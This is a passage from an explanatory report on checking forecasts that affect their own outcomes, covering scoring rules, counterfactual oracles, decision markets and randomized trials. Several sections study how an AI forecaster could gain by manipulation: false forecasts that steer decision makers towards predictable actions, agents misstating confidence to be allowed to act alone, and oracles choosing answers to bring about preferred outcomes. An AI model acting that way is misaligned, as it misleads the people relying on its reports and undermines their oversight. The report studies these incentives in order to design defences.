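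One experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) produced this kind of false accuracy. The 201 participants played five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI" had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the player would take both. The AI made no real predictions. It gave some players the prediction "only Box B" every round and gave the others "both boxes" every round. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because players who were predicted to take both boxes increasingly did so.

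Naito and Shirado say this is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning could also explain it, since Box B was always empty for the second group and taking both boxes at least paid $1. Either way, someone who saw only the accuracy figures could think the AI was getting better at predicting what people would do.

### Changing the scoring rule

Scoring rules can reward a wrong forecast even when only one forecast is self-consistent. The expected Brier score is (p − f)² + f(1 − f), where p is the forecast and f is the event's true probability after publication. A performative forecast changes f, so the forecaster can reduce the second term by making the event more predictable.

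Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the true probability f(p) = 0.255 + 0.5p. The self-consistent answer is 51%, with an expected Brier score of 0.2499. Announcing 100% raises the true probability to 75.5% and lowers (improves) the expected score to 0.245, even though the forecast is wrong by 24.5 percentage points. In the outbreak example, the Brier score favors the self-consistent answer only because that answer is exactly 50%.

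Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the forecast affects the outcome and the best-scoring report is not self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent unless it gives one outcome a probability of 100%. The problem can be partly remedied for yes-or-no questions if the designer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts can move the outcome. The designer can then choose a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring report as close to self-consistent as desired.

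That rule is impractical because it makes accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. The rule still favors the highest or lowest self-consistent answer, which are 90% and 10% in the bank example. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

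Forecasting separately for each decision does not solve the scoring problem either, because a forecaster may still gain by steering policymakers towards the decision whose result is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues instead propose removing the term f(1 − f) from the score. If n cases receive the same forecast p and the event happens in a share o of them, the penalty is

(p − o)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1).

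The subtraction corrects for the gap that chance alone would create between p and o. The resulting penalty averages 0.06 for the false forecast of 100% in the earlier example and zero for the self-consistent forecast of 51%. The method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, so the overseer would have to find several banks whose customers react alike. All three self-consistent forecasts about the bank also have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster can still choose among them.

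Another option is to train the forecaster without rewarding it for its effect on outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss methods that fit each new forecast to the outcomes that followed the previous one. In the outbreak example, a model that starts at 80% would move to 32%, then 61%, 44% and 54%, and eventually settle at 50%. The bank forecaster would fall to 10% if it started at 50%, but rise to 90% if it started at 70%. Training would not reward it for causing a bank run, but whether it predicted one would depend on an arbitrary starting point.

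### Hiding the answer at random

An AI system that only answers questions is known as an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that gains nothing by influencing events. For the outbreak, it would work like this:

1. The oracle submits a probability, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small, say 1%.
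3. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits to see whether the outbreak happens and scores the oracle with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise, the officials read the answer, and the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever happens.

Only erased answers can earn a reward, and an erased answer cannot affect whether an outbreak happens. So the oracle does best by reporting the probability of an outbreak when nobody reads its answer, which is 80%.

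The random draw makes "if nobody had read the answer" a condition that really occurs. Since the erased cases are a random sample, the overseer can check the oracle's answers against their outcomes in the ordinary way. Comparing the erased cases with the published ones also shows the effect of publishing. If outbreaks follow 80% of erased warnings and 32% of published ones, publishing a warning lowers the risk by 48 percentage points.

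Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true once read. The network was trained only on cases where its prediction was erased before anyone read it. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not when people read the prediction, because the network had learned to predict the profit a company would make if nobody did, which was always too low.

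The main drawback is that erased warnings help nobody. In the outbreak example, each erasure leaves the public with an 80% risk instead of 32%. Erasing answers less often reduces this harm but slows learning, because at a rate of 1% it takes about 10,000 questions to get 100 scored answers.

The outcome must also be observable when the answer is erased. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The officials must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might then base its answer on how people would react to the second oracle's answer.

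*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) suggests a version in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. This version withholds no real warnings, but it gives the overseer no erased cases to check.

### Answering with a range

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle describes the wrong situation, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and the person who asked does read it. Whether this matters depends on the decision. Officials deciding whether to issue a warning need to know that the risk is 80% without one. A hospital planning its beds after the warning has gone out needs to know the risk that remains.

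Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people. He worries that when several answers are self-consistent, the oracle has to choose one, and a capable system could learn to use that choice to bring about outcomes it prefers. He therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule fixed in advance. The rule selects the smallest set that consists of exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted and acted on any part of the set, or ignored it.

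In the outbreak example, the probability is 80% if readers ignore the answer and 32% if they believe an answer of 80%. If the answer has to be an unbroken range and readers react to the middle of whatever range they adopt, the rule gives 32% to 80%. A reader who settles on 32% makes the true probability 61%, and one who accepts the whole range reacts to its midpoint, 56%, which makes the true probability 46%. Both results are inside the range. The answer is correct but too vague to help the hospital much.

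Heitzig's example is a startup whose chance of success depends on what investors read. Publishing a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would make the chance equal to the forecast, and with no forecast the chance is 40%. The smallest set includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, because reactions that start from 40% drift downwards. A variant that must include every self-consistent answer gives a range of 10% to 90%. The system has no choice under either rule, but its designers must choose the rule, and their choice greatly affects the result.

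The rule also requires knowing how people would react to each possible report. Heitzig lists estimating those reactions as an open problem, because outcomes show only how people reacted to the report they received.

### The Scientist AI proposal

The nonprofit LawZero is developing the Scientist AI, a system meant to predict without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, the Predictor. Developers would train the Predictor on a fixed body of data to estimate probabilities supported by that data. No part of training may reward or select a version of the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

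The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training the Predictor on questions about how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer. For the outbreak, the correct response is 32% if the system were to announce 80%, and 50% if it were to announce 50%. Each question has a single correct answer, so there is no need to choose between self-consistent forecasts.

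A separate program, the Scaffold, makes that choice. It looks for a self-consistent forecast and, if there are several, selects one by written criteria. One possible criterion is to prefer the forecast with the least predicted harm, which for the bank would mean publishing 10%. This still steers the outcome, but people can audit the criteria. Heitzig offers his own rule as a neutral criterion for this step, though he notes that it produces a set, whereas the Scaffold publishes a single answer.

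The safety case is theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues do not test it on a working system. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if such Predictors are rare to begin with and training does not make them much more common. They also give reasons to expect both conditions to hold. Accuracy is a separate problem, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring correct answers to questions about announcements the system might have made is still an open problem.

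The proposal also restricts how an overseer can use forecast scores. Suppose a health ministry publishes warnings from five versions of a model and keeps the version with the best Brier score. This favors versions whose warnings make outbreaks easier to predict, even if nobody trained them to do that. Bengio and colleagues therefore rule out selecting versions by the errors they make after deployment, though developers may add the observed outcomes to the data for later training. Selecting versions by their scores on randomly erased forecasts would avoid this pressure, because those forecasts could not have affected the outcomes.

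## Predictions about several actions when only one is taken

Many models affect outcomes by informing a decision, and that decision determines which of their predictions anyone can check. This hides honest mistakes and can reward a forecaster for making deliberately false predictions.

### The applicants a lender refuses

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants. Its model gives 600 of them a 90% chance of repaying and the other 400 a 50% chance. The lender breaks even if about 70% of borrowers repay, so it lends only to the 600, and 540 of them repay. The model looks perfectly calibrated, but the lender's records would be the same if 75% of the refused applicants would also have repaid. In that case, the lender would keep turning away a profitable group.

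Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects which cases get an outcome, or "label". If the model is too optimistic about a group, the lender lends to them and sees the defaults, but if it is too pessimistic, the lender refuses them and never learns whether they would have repaid. Retraining on the new loans doesn't correct this pessimism, since those loans include nobody from the refused group.

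Exceptions made by staff are a poor substitute for the missing data. Suppose a loan officer interviews the 400 and lends to the 50 who impress her most, of whom 45 repay. The other 350 impressed her less, so their repayment rate could be much lower. The same kind of confounding made open surgery for kidney stones look worse than it was.

Choosing borrowers by lottery avoids selection bias. If the lender lends to 40 of the 400 applicants at random and 30 repay, the estimated repayment rate is 75%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the model's prediction of 50% is almost certainly wrong. This test is risky for the lender because about 20 of the 40 would have defaulted if the model had been right.

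### When the best-looking action wins

Unlike the lender's model, which is wrong by accident, a forecaster scored for accuracy can have a reason to be wrong on purpose. The forecasts influence which action the decision maker takes, and only the forecast for that action is scored.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analyzed this problem in 2010. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats their example, in which two actions have success rates of 50% and 25%. Here the actions are treatments A and B, and the medical director always chooses the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster reports 50% and 25%, the director chooses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A, the director chooses B. The 25% forecast for B is accurate and has a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.19. The false forecast for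 A goes undetected because no patient receives A.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make full honesty the forecaster's single best strategy. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a rule from Othman and Sandholm's work that gives a weaker guarantee. The rule pays 2p − p² if the chosen treatment succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the forecast for that treatment. An honest forecaster expects p², which is 0.25 if the director chooses A and 0.06 if the director chooses B. The forecaster therefore wants the director to choose the better treatment and has to forecast it honestly to get the highest expected payment.

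This rule has two limitations. The forecaster can report any figure below 50% for B without penalty. The designer must also specify which outcomes are good, which is easy for recovery but hard for a policy with many effects. The Brier and logarithmic scores don't require this step because they treat all outcomes alike. But as Hudson explains, Othman and Sandholm showed that no rule of this kind can give even the weaker guarantee when the decision maker relies on one forecaster and always takes the preferred action.

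The problem is worse when several forecasters take turns and each earns a reward for improving on the previous forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve that forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she considers the worse option, and she earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

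*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) finds a related conflict in AI agents that are allowed to act alone only if they report enough confidence. Here every task produces an outcome that can be used to score the agent's reported confidence, but the agent also gets a reward for the task if it is allowed to act alone. That reward can outweigh the score it would lose by misstating its confidence.

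### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues solve this by having the decision maker choose partly at random. The forecaster reports a probability of success for every action. The decision maker then assigns each action a probability of selection, r_a, which can depend on the forecasts but must be above zero. After drawing an action and observing the outcome, the decision maker divides the score for that action's forecast by r_a.

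To see why this works, let S_a be the expected score of the forecast for action a when the decision maker takes that action. The forecaster's overall expected score is

Σ r_a × (S_a / r_a) = Σ S_a.

The chances of selecting each action cancel out, so the forecaster's expected total score is the same as if the decision maker had tried every action and scored every forecast. The forecaster can still influence the decision but gains nothing by doing so.

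Suppose the director chooses the treatment with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The honest forecaster expects a total score of 0.4375, made up of 0.25 for A and 0.1875 for B. Reporting 20% for A adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the unavoidable 0.25 for A, raising it to 0.34. The director now chooses B 99% of the time, but the lie still makes the expected total 0.09 worse.

A scoring rule can give experts a reason to predict every action honestly only if each action has some chance of being chosen. If two experts agree about A but disagree about B, which the director never chooses, any given report earns both of them the same expected score. No scoring rule can then make each of them prefer their own honest report. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question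 they know the assistant never grades.

The method needs many more patients when one treatment has a small chance of being drawn. If the director draws B with a 1% chance, the score for B's forecast is multiplied by 100 whenever B is drawn. A 25% forecast for B then scores 6.25 if the patient does not recover and 56.25 if the patient does, while the forecast for A scores about 0.25 either way. The average is still 0.4375, but the standard deviation of a single score is 2.8, compared with 0.31 if each treatment had an even chance. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.045, half the amount by which the lie worsens the average score, would take about 4,000 patients instead of about 50.

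In a market, these weights can occasionally leave the organizer owing a very large sum. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance arrangement that transfers this risk to a third party.

The decision maker must also take the worse action whenever the lottery selects it. If the lottery selects B 1% of the time, the overall recovery rate falls only from 50% to 49.75%, but the patients who receive B bear the whole loss. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to a sufficiently bad action at any probability. A hospital, for example, could not give a lethal dose to one patient in a hundred to encourage honest forecasts. Hudson also objects that people may not know the exact probabilities they are assigning.

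The decision maker can avoid the lottery by asking only for a recommendation and paying the expert according to how good the result is. The expert then does best by naming the best action. Chen and colleagues prove that this works for decision makers who want the highest expected value, among others. However, the director would learn little about the rejected treatment, so could not tell whether the recommended one was slightly better or much better.

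### Judging a new policy from old decisions

An organization that has randomized some decisions can also use its records to estimate how a different policy would have performed, by dividing by the chance of selection. This method is called inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose there are n old cases. In case i, the old policy took action a_i with probability b_i, and the outcome was y_i. If the new policy would have taken that same action with probability π_i, its estimated average outcome is

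(1/n) Σ y_i × π_i / b_i.

Among similar cases, an action that the old policy took with probability b makes up a share b of the records. Weighting each of that action's records by π/b changes the share to π, which is the share the action would have under the new policy.

The lender can use each applicant's chance of approval to estimate how many loans would be repaid if it approved everyone. It approved all 600 stronger applicants, so each of their 540 repaid loans counts once. The 400 weaker applicants each had a 10% chance in the lottery, so each of their 30 repaid loans counts ten times. The estimate is 540 + 300 = 840 repaid loans, or 84% of applicants. The raw repayment rate among the 640 borrowers was 89%, which is too high because stronger applicants are overrepresented. Applying the same weights raises the model's Brier score from 0.10 for the borrowers to 0.15 for all applicants.

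Suppose another 200 applicants had no credit history and the lender excluded them from the lottery. Approving everyone would include them, but b is zero for their approval, so there are no outcomes to weight. Anywhere from none to all of them might repay, so the repayment rate for all 1,200 could be between 70% and 87%. Leaving them out of the sum amounts to assuming that none would repay. Another ten years of records under the same policy would not narrow the range.

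The overlap condition fails here. It requires that, for each type of case, the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. A tiny chance satisfies the condition, but a single loan approved with a 1 in 1,000 chance then counts as a thousand loans and can dominate the estimate. The recorded chances must also be correct. If loan officers secretly replaced some lottery winners with applicants they preferred, the weights would no longer correct for how the borrowers were chosen.

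### The dispute over decision markets

A conditional prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay $1 if an outcome occurs, but the organizer refunds everyone if a stated condition is not met. A company's board might run one market on the company's future share price if the board fires the chief executive, and another on the price if it doesn't. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that decision makers compare such prices to choose between options. He later called the use of this idea in government "futarchy".

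Traders' prices may reflect the reasons for a decision as well as its effects. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example with an AI forecaster. The company asked Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an AI-caused disaster with over $1 billion in damage if the United States paused frontier AI training by law before the end of 2026. The forecast was 62% with a pause and 8% without one. The model's explanation was that Congress would pass such a law only after a severe shock, which would make large damages likely, not that the pause itself would cause disasters. This was a sensible conditional prediction, but a policymaker who read it as an interventional one would wrongly conclude that a pause would raise the risk.

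The blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* that letting the market make the decision does not solve this. In the example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organizer flips the coin whose contracts close at the higher price, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds contracts on the other.

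Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it, and traders who bought B will collect $1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. Buying B at price u therefore returns 0.59 + 0.41u on average, which is more than u at any price below $1.

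Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this market, with the truth about coin B to be announced 24 hours before it closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, reports that B quickly rose to 90%. Another user opened side markets to try to correct the price, but the gap remained. A price of 90 cents would be fair if traders saw about a 14% chance that the market would pick the wrong coin even after the announcement. This was only one market, but it behaved as Dynomight had predicted.

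The early price was misleading, but it did not have to cause a bad decision, because everyone would know what coin B was by closing time. Choosing with that knowledge gives an 84% chance of heads. So Dynomight devised a second version in which the price can still be wrong when the decision is made. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30, settles the market immediately if it is 1, reveals coin B if it is 2, and otherwise does nothing. The decision is then equally likely to come before or after the reveal.

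If the decision comes first, the organizer flips B, which has a 59% chance of heads. If the reveal comes first, contracts on B stand only if it always lands heads. The fair price before the reveal is therefore 0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or 74 cents, so an early decision picks B over A, the better coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But if B had just a 45% chance of being the always-heads coin, the same calculation would give 62 cents, and an early decision would still pick B, lowering the chance of heads by 15 points.

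Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that both versions produce badly biased prices and that acting on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. To prevent this, he proposes announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand and letting people with inside knowledge trade. If the right time is uncertain, the organizer can run a market just before each possible decision, with coin A, coin B, and waiting as the three options.

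This solves the second coin problem, but new information can also come from other traders. In Dynomight's example, a trader thinks a coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, and the organizer will flip it only if the price settles above 50 cents. Other traders may know more, so a high final price would be evidence that heads is more likely than the trader thought. The trader should therefore bid more than 40 cents. A commenter replied that this reasoning applies only while the bid is unlikely to trigger the flip, because a trader whose own bid triggers it owns an overpriced contract. That limits the bias for leading options. In the second coin game, however, B is overpriced even while it leads, because a reveal may still come before the decision.

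Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts cannot fix a market that cancels bets if the final price is below some threshold. Two traders can agree about every case where their bets would stand but disagree about the cases where the organizer would cancel them, so they would bid the same amount despite having different beliefs about the coin. Chen and colleagues make a similarly structured argument about two experts who disagree only about an action nobody takes.

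Dynomight wants more of these markets, as long as people treat the prices like observational statistics, and accepts that methods such as randomization can fix the flaw, though with drawbacks. The Manifold newsletter accepts that the coin market failed but calls the setup artificial, since traders knew the exact odds and a decisive announcement was scheduled before the market closed. But scheduled announcements are common in practice. For example, a board might open a market on its chief executive in March and decide in May, after the quarterly results.

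No one knows how often the bias would reverse a real decision. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* constructs a case in which the bias makes a company keep a chief executive it should fire, but he calls this a worst case and the problem rare overall. He suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals a market would approve, to get a fair estimate of what happens without them. A commenter asked whether the contracts would need to pay out only on random rejections. They probably would, because if the market would approve half of all proposals, random rejections would make up only about 5% of all rejections, and the price would mostly reflect proposals rejected on merit.

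Another suggestion, from the blogger Scott Alexander in *Mantic Monday* (2026), is to have traders predict what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. In his example, Democratic policies always produce three percentage points more growth than Republican ones, but an oil discovery before the election would both raise growth and help the Republicans win. Ordinary conditional markets therefore show a Democratic advantage of only 1.4 points. On the eve of the election everyone knows whether there is oil, so the conditional prices differ by three points with or without it. Traders predicting those prices in advance would also predict a three-point difference. The correction fails if voters act on something traders still don't know, such as private signs of an improving economy.

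FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising a decision maker who will choose soon, and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. It uses this method only when a single decision maker supplies the context and the choice is hard to reverse, as in awarding a grant. The company says the resulting reasoning resembles that of a good human adviser. The forecaster's track record on ordinary questions is not evidence that these hypothetical forecasts are accurate, because only the outcome of the chosen option can be observed after each grant decision.

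### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson proposes a way to keep forecasters honest without randomizing the choice of action. Two forecasters predict the outcome of every action. After the outcome of the chosen action is known, each receives the other's Brier score minus their own, which is positive if they were more accurate. Since one forecaster's gain is the other's loss, neither benefits from steering the decision maker towards a more predictable action.

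In the earlier example, treatments A and B work for 50% and 25% of patients. Suppose the director takes the more optimistic of the two forecasts for each treatment and chooses the treatment that looks better. If both forecasters falsely report 20% for A, the director chooses B and both get zero. But if either switched to the true 50%, the director would choose A, and the honest forecaster would expect to gain 0.09 from the other. If one forecaster instead exaggerates B's chance to 60%, the director chooses B, and an honest rival expects to gain 0.12.

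Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing their report, the director takes the best action and both forecasts for it are honest. Othman and Sandholm's result doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a single forecaster. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can provide this guarantee.

The guarantee does not cover the other actions. Both forecasters could report 0% for B, and the director would still correctly choose A but could believe that it raises recovery by 50 percentage points over B when the true figure is 25. To expose the error, one forecaster would have to get the director to choose B by forecasting more than 50% for it, and that forecast would be at least as inaccurate as the rival's 0%. The logarithmic score rules out this lie, because a forecast of 0% for something that can happen has an infinite expected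 penalty, but it can still leave smaller errors in place.

A decision maker can get honest forecasts for more actions by randomizing among them. With competing forecasters, the decision maker needs to randomize only among actions they would be willing to take, so the hospital can leave out the lethal dose. Hudson also considers always taking an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. In theory this makes the forecasters honest about everything, but the slightest difference between their estimates would then determine the choice, however bad the action.

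The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If two copies of a model share a mistaken belief about A, both get zero and the competition doesn't reveal the mistake. The director could still find it by checking the forecasts against the outcomes.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Training took into account how each model's forecasts changed the simulated decision maker's choice, which gave the models an incentive to manipulate that choice. Models trained in the ordinary way became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all eight actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed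 most of the manipulation from models that had already learned it. The decision maker usually favored better-looking actions but gave every action some chance, so the main experiment tested competition and randomization together. Results were similar when the decision maker chose only among the better half of the actions.

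## Testing predicted effects with randomized trials

Through its lottery, the lender observed outcomes for applicants it would normally have refused. A randomized trial assigns every participant by lottery. Because only chance determines who gets which action, the difference in average outcomes between the groups estimates the average treatment effect, which is the mean difference in outcome between taking an action and not taking it. An overseer can compare that estimate with the effect a model predicted.

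Suppose 50% of a hospital's patients finish their course of tablets, and a model predicts that a phone call from a nurse would raise this to 55%. The predicted effect is 5 percentage points.

### From prediction to verdict

The test has four steps:

1. Before the trial starts, the medical director registers the prediction in a dated public record. The entry states the forecast for each group, who will take part, which outcome counts, and when staff will measure it.
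2. A computer assigns each patient at random either to get a call or not. Researchers call the two groups the arms of the trial.
3. Staff work out the share of patients in each arm who finished their tablets, and subtract one from the other. Patients who never answered the phone still count in the call arm, because leaving them out would compare people who answer their phones with people in general.
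4. The director compares the estimated effect with the registered one, allowing for chance.

If the shares are r₁ and r₀ and the arms have n₁ and n₀ patients, the estimated effect is r₁ − r₀ and its standard error is

√(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀).

Suppose 530 of 1,000 patients finish their tablets with a call and 490 of 1,000 without one. The estimated effect of a call is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 8.4. The interval includes the predicted 5 points, but it also includes 8 points and zero, so the director has learned little about the model.

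To avoid this, researchers choose the size of the trial in advance. They usually want an 80% chance, called the power, of getting an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero if the predicted effect is real. The estimate varies around the true effect, and it clears that threshold 80% of the time only if the true effect is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. When about half the patients finish their tablets, the standard error with n patients per arm is √(0.5/n). Setting 2.80 standard errors equal to 0.05 gives

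n = 0.5 × (2.80/0.05)² ≈ 1,570 per arm.

An effect half as large needs four times as many patients.

Even 1,570 patients per arm is only enough to distinguish an effect of 5 points from zero. The 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 5 would also fit true effects of 2 and 8. Measuring the effect to within one point takes about 19,200 patients per arm. A trial of ordinary size can therefore easily refute a prediction of 20 points, but it can't do much to confirm that a prediction of 5 is more accurate than one of 7.

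Registration matters because a tester has many ways to make a prediction look good afterwards. If the calls had no effect and staff recorded 20 unrelated outcomes, there would be a 64% chance that at least one differed significantly between the arms. A developer could also run the model with many differently worded prompts and report the forecast that came closest. A registered plan still prevents this kind of selection when a trial's results are already public, but the model's training data may include those results.

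### Effects that differ between groups

A model may predict that some people will respond more than others. Suppose it predicts that calls add 8 points for patients who live alone and 2 points for everyone else, and each group makes up half the patients. To check these predictions, the director compares the two arms within each group.

Testing whether the effect differs between the two groups takes a much larger trial. With 1,570 patients per arm, the standard error is 2.5 points for each group's estimated effect and 3.6 points for the difference between the two effects. If the model is right, the true difference is 6 points, and the trial would detect it only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 4,360 patients per arm.

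Some models give every patient a different predicted effect. To check whether these predictions are calibrated, the director can sort the patients by predicted effect, divide them into fifths, and compare the average prediction in each fifth with the observed difference between the trial arms in that fifth. If the predictions are unrelated to how patients respond, the observed effects will be about the same in every fifth. The sorting must use only information from before the trial, since the calls could change anything recorded later. This comparison doesn't test individual predictions, because a fifth with an average effect of 8 points could include people whom the calls discouraged.

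Language models seem to predict differences of this kind less accurately than overall effects. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a study by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Some of that gap may arise because the original experiments estimate interactions less precisely, so those results are a less reliable standard for comparison.

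### Good outcome forecasts with wrong effects

A model can forecast outcomes well and still be wrong about effects. Suppose the true shares are 50% without a call and 55% with one, and the arms are the same size. Here is how four invented models would score:

| Model | Forecast without a call | Forecast with a call | Predicted effect | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 0.2488 |
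| B | 52.5% | 52.5% | none | 0.2494 |
| C | 55% | 50% | −5 points | 0.2513 |
| D | 70% | 75% | 5 points | 0.2888 |

A forecast that is off by 5 points adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the expected Brier score. Model C makes that error in both arms, in opposite directions, so it predicts that a helpful call does harm. Its score is only 0.0025 worse than a perfect model's. Model D predicts the effect exactly but has by far the worst score, because it overstates both shares by 20 points.

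Differences between patients matter much more to the score. If a model learned which patients tend to finish their tablets, and this cut its squared error by 15%, its score would improve from 0.25 to about 0.21. That gain is 15 times the difference between A and C, and the model could achieve it without learning anything about phone calls.

Errors in predicted outcomes don't prove that the predicted effects are wrong either. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, written for the Pew Research Center, that AI-generated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Such an error would cancel out of a predicted effect if it were the same in both arms, as model D's error is. A tester can find out only by comparing predicted effects with measured ones.

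### Survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues did this on a large scale in a 2026 *Nature* study. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical person, the text that one arm of an experiment had read, and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They then calculated the predicted effect as the difference between the average simulated answers in two arms.

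The predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 overall, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, in a 2024 version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. In the *Nature* version, the correlations also remained high for studies not published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so leakage is unlikely to explain the result.

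The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones. Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, so the correlation doesn't show this error.

Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The predicted and actual effects have a correlation of 1. But if a message must add at least 3.5 points to be worth its cost, three messages qualify according to the predictions and only one actually does. The model's errors are 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, the same as if it had predicted no effect for every message. The model is useful for choosing which message to try first, but its raw predictions are no better than zeros for deciding whether any message is worth sending.

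Halving the predictions would correct the exaggeration in this example. In practice, the tester has to estimate the correction from past experiments and check it on new ones, because the exaggeration may differ between topics.

The *Nature* study also covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which each test many treatments at once. The correlations were lower for these effects but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The treatments in a megastudy usually share one goal, such as getting people to exercise, so their effects may be similar in size and hard to rank. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

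Testing a forecaster on a single experiment can be misleading. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts against one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Because all the effects came from the same study, a forecaster who understood that one subject could do well on all of them.

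Field experiments test what people do in their ordinary lives, and a model's accuracy in predicting them is harder to interpret. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system that uses a language model to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments. *The AI interviewer* reports that it was correct about 78% of the time. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that the system chose between possible outcomes and did worse on studies about gender and studies in non-Western settings. Choosing the right outcome doesn't require knowing the size of an effect. Published experiments also tend to find what their designers expected, so the system's accuracy is best compared with that of someone who always picks the expected result.

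### Two vaccination trials

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested predictions about behavior that officials had verified in records. They used two trials of efforts to get more people vaccinated against COVID-19.

The Swedish trial randomized 8,286 adults individually. One group was promised 200 kronor, about $24, for getting vaccinated. Three others got a quiz, an exercise in thinking of arguments, or a prompt about the benefits to other people. A fifth group got no reminders, and the rest formed the control group. The Ghanaian trial included 3,075 people in 234 villages and randomized by village. Residents watched a video that gave a health message, offered about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated, or was unrelated to vaccination.

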